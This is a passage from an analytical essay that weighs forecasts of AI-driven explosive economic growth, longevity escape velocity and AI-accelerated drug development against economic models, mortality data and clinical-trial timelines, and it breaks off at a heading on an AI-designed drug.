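where c is the cost of an AI that does one person's work and s is the share of output saved. They assume that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which puts c at about $15,000 at 2023 prices. The economy would then have to save only 20 percent of its output, as many Western countries have done. But if the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which is Kurzweil's figure, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. Chip prices halve about every two and a half years, so they would take roughly eight years to make up the difference. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies. An industrial welding robot alone costs around $100,000.

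Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent it, because the profits from evading the rules would be enormous. From the 1780s to the 1840s, for example, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers got both out of the country.

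### Weak links

The main objection is that production involves many different tasks, and the slowest of them can hold up the rest. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that applies this idea to AI, automating research can lead to a singularity under certain conditions, but growth can also stay modest even after machines do nearly all the tasks. As automated goods get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever still needs human work, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

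How much a weak link matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5 and a task's price falls 1 percent relative to other tasks, firms increase their relative use of it by only 0.5 percent. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens if some tasks become free and unlimited while everything else stays the same:

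new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of output that those tasks account for. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the right-hand side is 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's law again. Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so free and unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti suppose that work done at a computer accounts for one-third of output. Making all of that work free would raise output by 50 percent, or about 4 percent a year if the change takes a decade.

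The formula assumes that people freed by automation add nothing elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar calculation but let all the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks, which squares the gain when σ is 0.5. The table compares the two assumptions and adds the lower elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

| Tasks that become free | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.5, freed workers and machines move | Output, σ = 0.3 |
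|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent) | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.01 times |
| Computer work (one-third) | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 1.2 times |
| 90 percent of the economy | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times |

Output growing by 30 percent a year would take almost 18 years to increase a hundredfold. If AI automated 90 percent of tasks within that time, growth would be explosive for a while even with permanent weak links. But this calculation assumes unlimited AI labour, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could simulate at most 100 million workers.

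The answer is also very sensitive to σ. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States give values from 0.45 to 0.87. At 0.87, making one-third of the economy free would raise output about fifteenfold. These estimates are an imperfect guide, though, because σ in the formula describes how easily tasks replace each other, while the studies measure how easily capital replaces labour.

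### If robots take over physical work too

About two-thirds of output goes to pay workers. If AI and robots did all of their work for free, output would triple under the formula when σ is 0.5. More importantly, machines could then build more machines, and the economy would no longer depend on a slowly growing number of people. Jones and Tonetti's model and Erdil and Besiroglu's both produce explosive growth in this case, unless land, energy or raw materials run short.

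The effect of AI on economic growth depends heavily on whether a few tasks can never be automated. As possible examples, Jones and Tonetti suggest running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building, and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A robot might eventually learn to do the wiring. But if people will only watch human athletes, no improvement in robots can automate professional sport.

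If 5 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. Before then, automating the other 95 percent multiplies output by 20 if σ is 0.5, or by about 3.6 if it is 0.3. Spread over twenty years, this would mean growth of about 16 or 6.6 percent a year. Tasks that can never be automated therefore rule out endless explosive growth, but they still allow two decades of faster growth than rich countries have ever had.

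Jones and Tonetti studied the history of automation in the United States to estimate how quickly it might proceed. They found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth through 2023 would have been lost. These figures rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks people had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the gap between machines' and people's improvement in private business could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year.

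They then simulated two futures. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some tasks still require people.

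The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual rate, so the economy isn't on that path, although it could join it later. In the slow simulation, growth is practically the same for 75 years whether or not machines will eventually be able to do everything, so growth data from that period would do little to settle the question.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says growth won't speed up much until people have automated the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. Computers may do calculations instantly, for example, but people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen much sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones. Coey (2026), in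 *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement mainly to weak links. The two camps' models agree about what happens once machines can do every task, but differ on how soon the last tasks will be automated, if they ever are.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an economic singularity, which he defined as a point after which growth rises sharply because improvements in computing and AI keep feeding further improvements. He argued that the key question was how easily information technology could replace other inputs. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* summarises a version of his model in which capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and information capital is 1.25. In this version, growth accelerates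 even though the pace of innovation is constant, because capital can replace labour and takes over a growing share of production.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this model. Four gave negative or ambiguous results, and two gave weakly positive ones. Even the positive trends would have taken until about 2100 or later to reach the levels at which growth takes off in his model. In the final version, Nordhaus (2021) still concluded that the singularity was not near.

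Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated the work, keeping three of the six tests and dropping the other three, which are hard to measure or interpret. The table shows the results as of July 1, 2026.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | Ambiguous | Dropped |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
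| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official statistics miss a growing part of productivity growth | Negative | Dropped |

The Stanford lab tracks twelve indicators, including those it has added. Six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence. The lab sees "no decisive evidence" overall.

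Even the two strong results are little evidence of an effect from AI. Stanford compares each indicator with the range expected if the indicator had stopped trending in 2010. A share that has only kept rising as it did before 2019 can therefore count as strong evidence, as happened with capital's share of income and the share of capital made up of software and research. Both trends started long before modern AI and could have other causes.

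One of the added indicators tests the argument for explosive growth more directly. Stanford calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to machines and other capital instead of labour, all the way down the supply chain. If this share reached 100 percent for electronics, machines would be making computers without any human work. It is currently flat or slightly falling.

### What the figures for 2026 show

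US productivity, measured as output per hour worked, rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). In the third quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but quarterly figures are volatile. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. Over ten years, the faster rate would raise productivity by 24 percent instead of 16 percent. This is a valuable improvement but far from explosive growth, and part of it came before companies had today's AI. Stanford finds that growth in total output is close to its historical average.

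*One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports a more optimistic reading by Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs the Stanford lab. He thinks productivity follows a J-curve, in which companies first spend heavily on reorganising around a new technology and see the gains later, and that this "harvest phase" began in 2025. The J-curve is a good reason not to take low productivity growth as proof that AI is useless, but five months later his lab found no break in productivity growth.

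CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that recent productivity gains came mostly from people working fewer hours, whereas rising output drove the gains of the 1990s computer boom from the start. In the third quarter of 2026, however, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7 percent while hours barely changed. A few more quarters like that would strengthen Brynjolfsson's case.

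AI may have had little effect on productivity so far because people use it for only a small part of their work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites estimates that workers used generative AI during 5.7 percent of US working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. Even if people got twice as much done in those hours, the result would be a one-time rise in total output of less than 6 percent. These figures are more than a year old, and the use of AI agents has grown since then.

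Weak links already limit AI's effect in programming, where AI is most useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match. The formula with σ at 0.5 would give roughly that increase in releases if writing code made up a little over a third of the work of releasing software. Programmers still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

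Stripe has the most striking figures. Kahn reports that the number of companies incorporated through its Atlas service more than doubled in 2026 and that new sign-ups rose by 50 percent, the biggest increase in its history. The median new business earned 50 percent more than the median had at the same stage in 2025. But Stripe's customers are unusually likely to use new technology. Nationally, the number of one-person firms has risen by 20 percent since 2025, while the number of larger firms being created has stayed roughly flat. Some people starting one-person firms may be doing work they used to do as employees, which would add firms without adding much output.

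*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) explains why official statistics could miss part of AI's effect. National accounts have no separate category for AI, and when a company rents AI through the cloud, statisticians usually record the cost as a running expense instead of an investment. The paper estimates that making and using software already accounts for about half of US productivity growth. But its evidence on how companies combine AI with other inputs fits the weak-links explanation and suggests that companies haven't yet reorganised enough to benefit fully.

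### Investment, electricity and chips

Investment has grown much faster than productivity. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology companies made capital investments of $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly twice as much in 2026. The companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match. Wachter and Wachter infer the companies' expectations from this spending, and calculate that it would make sense if a boom multiplied the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. This estimate reflects what investors believe, and investors have been wrong about new technologies before.

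If AI could do any job, $760 billion would pay for roughly 50 million AI workers a year at Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of $15,000 each, compared with a US labour force of 165 million. At $150,000 each, it would pay for only 5 million. So whether chips are a serious limit depends largely on how much computing an AI worker needs, which nobody will know until one exists.

Electricity could become a limit sooner than money, since data centres can't run chips they can't power. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital may slow the growth of computing. They also describe an opposing loop, in which a richer economy can afford more computing power. So far the strain barely shows in national figures. Stanford finds that US electricity generation is growing slightly faster, but finds nothing unusual in total energy use. National totals can hide local shortages, though, which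 matter because a data centre needs its power in one place.

### Which figures would move first

If growth were about to accelerate, the signs would probably appear in computer investment and financial markets before they appeared in the growth figures. Companies have to build computers before AI can use them, and financial markets react to what people expect. The table lists the signs in the order they would likely appear, based mainly on Stanford's reasons for choosing its indicators.

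| Figure | Why it would change | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI | Companies build before they can produce | Forecast to roughly double |
| Real interest rates | People who expect to be much richer save less, so borrowers have to pay them more | Elevated, but within the historical range |
| Information technology's share of equipment | Computers replace other kinds of capital | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
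| Electricity generation | More computers need more power | Growing slightly faster than usual |
| Capital's share of the cost of electronics | Machines make machines with less human work | Flat or slightly falling |
| Productivity and output | Automation spreads through the economy | No clear break from the past |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab treated interest rates as neutral in an earlier version of its tracker and now counts them as mild evidence. But more government borrowing can also raise interest rates, and a speculative bubble can raise investment as easily as a real boom can. The early signs are therefore the most likely to be false alarms. Capital's share of the cost of electronics would probably change later, but a bubble could not easily produce a long rise towards 100 percent, because that would require factories, mines and power stations to run with fewer and fewer people.

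## What longevity escape velocity would require

Ray Kurzweil predicts that AI will soon help people reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year to people's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. After that, ageing would no longer bring people closer to death, although accidents and infections could still kill them.

### De Grey's original idea

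The idea comes from Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on the biology of ageing. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) compares growing old to walking off a cliff. A weak jetpack only delays the landing, but a strong enough one carries the person away from the ground. He argued that slow medical progress likewise postpones death, while fast enough progress makes a person's remaining life expectancy grow.

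He thought imperfect therapies could achieve this. He proposed therapies to repair seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage that build up with age. If the first versions lengthened healthy life by 30 percent, the people who got them would have about 20 extra years, during which researchers could develop better versions. In a later essay, *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007), he wrote that therapies giving middle-aged people 30 more years of youthful life would probably be enough.

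Small differences in age would then greatly affect how long people lived. People who were frail when the first therapies arrived might live only 20 to 30 years longer than their parents, while slightly younger people would still be healthy when the next therapies came. De Grey concluded that the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

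His dates were less consistent. In June 2004 he wrote that effective human therapies were probably at least 25 years away and might take 100. By December he said that they should be working in 20 years and that the first person to reach 1,000 "might be 60 already", according to Kurzweil Library's *‘We will be able to live to 1,000’* (2004). No such therapy was in use when the 20 years ended in 2024.

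### Kurzweil's version

In 2024 Kurzweil said that people who are diligent about their health gain up to four months of life from scientific progress for every year they live. He expected the gain to reach a full year between 2029 and 2035, because AI would be able to simulate biology and test billions of possible drug molecules. He also said that the risk of dying would stop rising with age.

Sources differ on when Kurzweil expects escape velocity. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), a review of his 2024 book, gives 2030. Business Today reported in 2026 that he expected it by 2032 and now put the return at about five months a year. The return will reach twelve months in about 2034 if it keeps growing by a quarter every two years, or in 2040 if it keeps growing by one month every two years. The reported returns are round numbers, so neither calculation is a reliable forecast.

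Business Today cites Kurzweil's successful predictions about the internet and smartphones as a reason to take him seriously. But those were about information technology, and new medicines also have to work safely in people. According to the same article, many therapies that look promising in the laboratory suffer setbacks in human tests because of safety concerns, regulation and the complexity of biology.

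### Life expectancy at birth and years still to live

Escape velocity concerns the years a living adult has left. Life expectancy at birth, the more familiar figure, can rise without any adult living longer. Suppose one baby in ten dies soon after birth and everyone else lives to 70, so life expectancy at birth is 63. If doctors save all the babies, it rises to 70, but a 40-year-old still has 30 years to live.

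Much of the past century's progress was of this kind. In the United States, life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, but gains from age 65 onwards were "quite slow", according to *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*. The pattern is similar across the world's countries. *Longer healthy life, but for how many?* reports that between 1990 and 2019 the average number of healthy years a newborn could expect rose by more than five, while for a 65-year-old it rose by only about 1.4, or 17 days per year.

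### How fast death rates would have to fall

An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years. This pattern is known as the Gompertz law, after the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz, who described it in 1825. If medicine also reduces the death rate at every age by a fraction d each year, a person whose risk is r today will have this risk in t years:

risk = r × 2^(t/8) × (1 − d)^t

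The first factor after r is the effect of aging, and the second is the effect of medical progress. They cancel out when d is 1 − 2^(−1/8), or about 8.3 percent. De Grey's figure was about 10 percent, because he assumed the risk rises by about that much with each year of age.

The table shows the formula's results for a 60-year-old with a 1 percent risk of dying within the year, if progress continues at the same rate forever.

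| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | Yearly risk at age 84 | Average years left at age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 percent | 22 |
| 1.5 percent | 5.6 percent | 25 |
| 4 percent | 3 percent | 31 |
| 6 percent | 1.8 percent | 42 |
| 8.3 percent | 1 percent | 100 |

Most of the benefit comes at the higher rates of progress. Raising the rate from zero to 4 percent a year adds nine years of life, while raising it from 6 to 8.3 percent adds 58.

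Actual progress has been near the top of the table. *Mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a long-term study of Western countries in which death rates fell by about 1 to 2 percent a year. According to Pensions Age (2016), actuaries at the time typically assumed that death rates would fall by a little over 1.5 percent a year, and one consultancy's model forecast less than 1 percent for people aged 55 to 65.

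Some groups have done much better for a time. *Trends in all-cause mortality and leading causes of death* reports that death rates among Chinese people aged 75 to 79 fell by 4.3 percent a year for men and 3.6 percent for women between 2009 and 2017. This is still only about half the required rate, and China was probably catching up by adopting treatments that richer countries already had. Even death rates from heart disease and strokes have fallen more slowly than escape velocity requires of death rates overall. Among people over 80 in France and the United Kingdom, death rates from cardiovascular disease fell by 38 percent between about 2000 and 2013, or almost 4 percent a year, according to *Decline of coronary heart disease mortality is strongly effected by changing patterns*. At the oldest ages there may be no progress at all. *Losing Ground*, a study of Swedish life expectancy, found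 no fall in death rates above age 100, although some other countries were still improving.

Kurzweil's figure of four months can also be checked against these rates. Halving the death rate at every age would give each person the risk of someone eight years younger, so a fall of 1.5 percent a year gives back about two months per year. The German study calculates this shift directly. The most common age at death in Germany has been rising by about 14 years per century for women and 21 for men, or 1.7 and 2.5 months a year. Death rates would have to fall by 2.8 percent a year to give back four months, and by 3.5 percent to give back five.

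Kurzweil may be right that diligent people do better than average, but he may also be counting months gained without scientific progress. The 60-year-old in the table has 22 years left on average if medicine does not improve. After surviving a year, the same person has lost only about nine months of remaining life expectancy, because the average at 60 included people who would die within the year. Survival alone therefore gives back almost three months. If Kurzweil's figure includes them, the remaining gain is close to the progress in the German data. Either way, getting back the full year requires death rates to fall by 8.3 percent a year.

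### Where the figure of 1,000 years comes from

If a person's yearly risk of dying never changes, the average number of years left is 1 divided by that risk. A constant risk of 0.1 percent, roughly that of a healthy young adult in a rich country, gives an average of 1,000 more years. About 37 percent of people would live at least that long, and half would die within about 690 years.

Fight Aging!'s *Where Does the 5000 Year Life Span Figure Come From?* (2004) explains such lifespans by comparing people who don't age to radioactive atoms. If the half-life is 500 years, someone who has lived 500 years has a 50 percent chance of living another 500, and so does someone who has lived 1,000. An average lifespan of 5,000 years, the figure in the title, would require a lower yearly risk of death, 0.02 percent.

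Living to 1,000 takes more than escape velocity. A 60-year-old whose annual risk of death stayed at 1 percent would have reached escape velocity but could expect only 100 more years. For that person to expect 1,000 more, medicine would have to return their risk to that of a young adult and keep it there for centuries.

*Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* models how long people would live if the basic risk of death stayed at that of a 30-year-old and the only remaining cause of ageing were somatic mutations, the errors that build up in the DNA of body cells. Half of all people would then die before an age somewhere between 146 and 194. The model assumes that nobody can slow these mutations or replace damaged organs, while de Grey's plan is to find ways around such limits. But the result means that therapies that dealt with most of ageing but left one cause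 untreated could double the human lifespan and still leave it far short of 1,000 years.

### Whether life expectancy is still rising steadily

The optimists' best evidence is the steady rise in record life expectancy. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) looked at the country where women lived longest in each year and found that the record had risen in a nearly straight line, by three months a year, for 160 years. Experts repeatedly announced a ceiling, but according to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy*, a country broke through each one within five years of its publication, on average. One study in 1928 put the maximum below 65, although life expectancy in New Zealand had already passed that maximum.

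Other demographers doubt that the line is straight. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that the pace has changed with the causes of progress, and was slower when most gains came from treating heart disease than when they came from fighting infections. Even if the line continues, life expectancy at birth would rise by only three months a year, while longevity escape velocity would require a rise of twelve months a year for adults.

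S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health at the University of Illinois at Chicago, predicted in 1990 that average life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested this with death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight longest-lived countries. Life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by 6.5 years over the period, but in most places the latest annual gains were below 0.2 years, according to Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024). The exceptions were South Korea and Hong Kong, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Even in Hong Kong, Olshansky's team expected only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

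A slowdown in life expectancy gains does not necessarily mean that people are near a biological limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) divided 13 Western European countries into 450 regions. The average yearly gain in life expectancy across these regions fell from about 100 days for men and 72 for women in the 1990s to 55 and 35 days in 2018–2019. But the region with the highest life expectancy kept gaining about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women over the whole period. If people were close to a biological limit, the leading regions should have slowed down first, but the regions that were already behind slowed down most.

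All these studies use period life expectancy, which is how long people would live on average if the death rates of a single year never changed. In reality, those rates change during people's lives. Cohort life expectancy follows the people born in one year until they die, so researchers have to forecast future death rates for generations that are still alive.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) forecasts life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the country where it was highest rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, the generation born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. But all six forecasting methods gave gains 37 to 52 percent smaller, and none of the generations studied was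 forecast to reach an average of 100.

Forecasts of this kind have been too pessimistic before. When Andrade and colleagues applied their methods to people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew, several methods underestimated those lifespans. Errors of that size would explain 13 to 79 percent of the gap between the forecasts for the leading country and the old trend, depending on the method. But the main cause of the slowdown has been observed rather than forecast. In Switzerland, which often leads the rankings, 70 percent of the slowdown comes from smaller gains before age 20, which everyone in the study has already reached. Child deaths are now so rare that preventing the rest would add little to the average lifespan.

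Andrade and colleagues also tested what would happen if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast. The Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the 0.52 of the earlier generations. This makes a return to the old trend unlikely, but it doesn't test escape velocity, because death rates in Western countries have been falling by 1 to 2 percent a year, and doubling that pace would bring it to only 2 to 4 percent.

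### Treating diseases and treating ageing

Believers in escape velocity reply that past trends come from treating diseases one at a time and are weak evidence about treatments for ageing itself. Blagosklonny (2021) makes this argument in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*. Restricted diets, certain drugs and genetic changes delay many age-related diseases together in animals and lengthen their maximum lifespan. He wrote that nobody had yet used such methods in people, so medicine had mostly helped patients live longer with their illnesses.

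If one disease caused a quarter of all deaths at every adult age, a complete cure would cut death rates by 25 percent, which is worth about 3.3 years of ageing. A person's risk of death would still double every eight years. To hold that risk constant, doctors would have to halve death rates at each age every eight years, bringing them to 1/32 of today's after 40 years. Olshansky compares the problem to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, with diseases as moles that come up faster and in greater numbers as people get older.

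A treatment that slowed ageing itself would make the target easier to reach. If the risk of death doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, death rates would have to fall by only 4.2 percent a year to offset that increase, about as fast as they fell among older men in China.

Olshansky accepts much of this. His team concluded that radical life extension is implausible in this century "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed", as quoted by AFAR, which funds research on ageing. Genetic Literacy Project's *Americans’ average lifespan now sits at 78 years* (2024) describes him as optimistic that scientists will develop something that slows ageing. It also reports that his results didn't change the mind of Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham who has bet that someone alive today will reach 150. Austad's bet had always depended on a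 breakthrough against ageing.

The demographic studies don't refute de Grey, who never claimed that ordinary medicine would be enough. They are a bigger problem for Kurzweil. The four or five months a year he cites come from existing medicine, which mostly treats single diseases. If gaining the full twelve months requires a different kind of medicine, he can't predict when it will happen by extending the present trend, because the date depends on when someone invents that medicine.

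There is also some evidence that ageing itself is hard to slow. James Vaupel, who helped discover the linear rise in life expectancy, also helped develop the hypothesis that the rate of ageing is fixed. On this view, people live longer because they reach old age in better health, but their risk of death then rises as quickly as ever. *Biodemography of Aging, Celebrating James W. Vaupel, PhD* (Christensen, 2023) describes comparisons with other primates that support this hypothesis. But these comparisons involve untreated animals, so they can't show whether a new drug could slow ageing.

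### What the death rates would look like

A gradual approach to escape velocity would show most clearly in the death rates of a single generation. Without medical progress, a generation's annual death rate rises by about 9 percent with each year of age. If death rates at each age fall by 1.5 percent a year, it still rises by about 7 percent. Near escape velocity, this increase would shrink towards zero. It would have to stay near zero for years to be a reliable sign, because death rates can drop sharply for a year or two after an epidemic. Life expectancy at 65 would also have to rise by almost nine months every year.

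Another sign of slower ageing would be a rise in the age at which the death rates of different populations meet. These rates become more alike with age and meet at about 95 to 100 in industrialized countries. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025), in *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, find that this meeting point has hardly moved in more than three decades, although death rates at younger ages have fallen a great deal.

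The record for the longest life reflects medical progress much more slowly. Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997 at 122, holds the record. The oldest living person, Ethel Caterham, turned 117 in August 2026, according to Brown's *What Stops Us From Living to 200*. Nobody can therefore break the record before 2032, however much medicine improves.

National figures might also not show escape velocity approaching. De Grey expects therapies to arrive in generations, and one that made people 30 years younger would cut their death rates to about 1/13 of their previous level in a single step, with no gradual acceleration beforehand. Kurzweil's claim covers only people who are diligent about their health, who may be too few to affect a national average. Researchers could test his claim by following such a group for several years to see whether their risk of death stops rising with age. A lower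 death rate than other people of the same age wouldn't be enough, since nonsmokers already have one.

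## How far AI can speed up medicine against ageing

Longevity escape velocity depends on treatments that slow or repair ageing itself, and nobody has yet shown that such a treatment works in people. Dario Amodei thinks AI could help produce such treatments within a decade of becoming powerful enough, and Demis Hassabis hopes for an end to all disease in about the same time. AI has already shortened the search for new drugs, but it has done much less to shorten the trials that test whether they work. Trials of drugs against ageing can be especially long.

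### What Amodei and Hassabis predict

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the five to ten years after powerful AI is built. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he lists what that progress might include. He expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He made the lifespan claim more conditionally at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He said that if people would need 100 years to double the lifespan, and AI can compress a century of biology into five to ten years, then doubling it in that time is "not at all crazy" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*).

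Amodei calls a doubling of the human lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. But much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, a gain that can't be repeated. Amodei accepts that slowing ageing will require different methods, but replies that smooth trends often combine very different causes. His evidence from animals is more relevant. Some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and some turtles live for 200 years. This suggests that the current human lifespan isn't a fixed limit, though it doesn't show that a drug could double it.

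His figure for cancer is also higher than the trend he cites would produce. He says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year. At that rate they would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, and a 95 percent fall would take almost 150 years.

Hassabis's forecast is broader and vaguer. When an interviewer asked him in April 2025 whether AI could end all disease, he said this was "within reach", perhaps "within the next decade or so", according to Business Today's *AI could kill all disease in just 10 years* (2025). He reasons that if researchers know a protein's structure, which his company's AlphaFold program predicts, they can work out what goes wrong in a disease and design a molecule that binds to the right place. By February 2026 he was describing a "new golden era of discovery" that would follow a difficult transition of 10 to 15 years, according to Lichtenberg's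 *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (2026). In August he said he would spend more time at Isomorphic, the drug-design company he also runs. He wrote in a post quoted in *Cure all disease* (2026) that it was time for AI to prove its value by helping to cure diseases like cancer.

Hassabis hasn't said whether he expects scientists to have designed the cures within a decade or patients to be taking them by then. A cure could easily take ten years to get from design to patients.

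### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that researchers think contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a compound that changes what the target does, improve the compound, and test it on cells and animals. A phase 1 trial then checks its safety, usually in a few dozen healthy people. Phase 2 looks for the right dose and the first signs of benefit in patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and a regulator reviews the results.

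In 2021, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade group, published average durations and success rates based on thousands of drug programmes from the previous decade. The table combines these figures with a rough estimate of five years for all work before the first trial.

| Step | Typical length | Share that pass | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, compound and animal tests | 5 years | No reliable figure | Most of the search, less of the animal testing |
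| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52 percent | Planning and paperwork |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29 percent | Planning, choice of patients, paperwork |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58 percent | Recruitment and paperwork |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91 percent | Preparing the application |

Only about 8 percent of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach patients, or one in 13.

AI's clearest gains are in the first row. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, says it now takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to having a candidate for trials. The industry average is two and a half to four years, according to the company's account in Springer Nature Communities, *AI Meets IPF*. AI can also speed up paperwork. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences with human-level performance at some tasks* (Buntz, 2025) reports Anthropic's statement that the drug company Novo Nordisk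 used Claude to cut the time for writing up a clinical study from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Ten weeks is less than 2 percent of the ten and a half years that trials and review take on average.

If AI cuts the search for a drug from five years to one and the trials take as long as before, a drug that succeeds at the first attempt reaches patients after 11.5 years instead of 15.5. The search is five times as fast, but the whole process is only about a quarter shorter. Even if the search took no time, the whole process would still take 10.5 years.

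Most drugs fail, most often in phase 2. A team whose drug fails there has lost 10.9 years under the old timetable, or 6.9 with the faster search, and has to start again. At a pass rate of 29 percent, a team needs about 3.5 attempts on average to get a drug through phase 2. If AI could also double the pass rate to 58 percent by predicting which drugs will work in people, the average would fall to 1.7 attempts.

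| Assumption | Years if the first drug succeeds | Average years, with a new attempt after each phase 2 failure |
|---|---|---|
| Search takes five years | 15.5 | 42.2 |
| Search takes one year | 11.5 | 28.4 |
| Search takes one year and phase 2 success doubles | 11.5 | 16.5 |

The last column ignores failures in the other phases and assumes that one team works alone. In practice many teams work on the same disease at once, so patients don't wait 42 years for every new treatment. But each extra attempt needs its own patients and money, and *Precision oncology in the age of AI* reports that developing an approved drug often costs more than $1 billion. Finding more promising compounds with AI takes far less money than running more trials, so better predictions of which compounds will work are worth more than a faster search for new ones.

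Amodei's timetable is much shorter because he expects the trials to shrink too. He allows about a year for a drug to get through the whole process and assumes that "a few tries" will be enough. He argues that trials are slow mostly because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a very large trial to detect such a small benefit and weigh it against the side effects. A trial of a highly effective drug would need fewer patients and less time.

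### Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug

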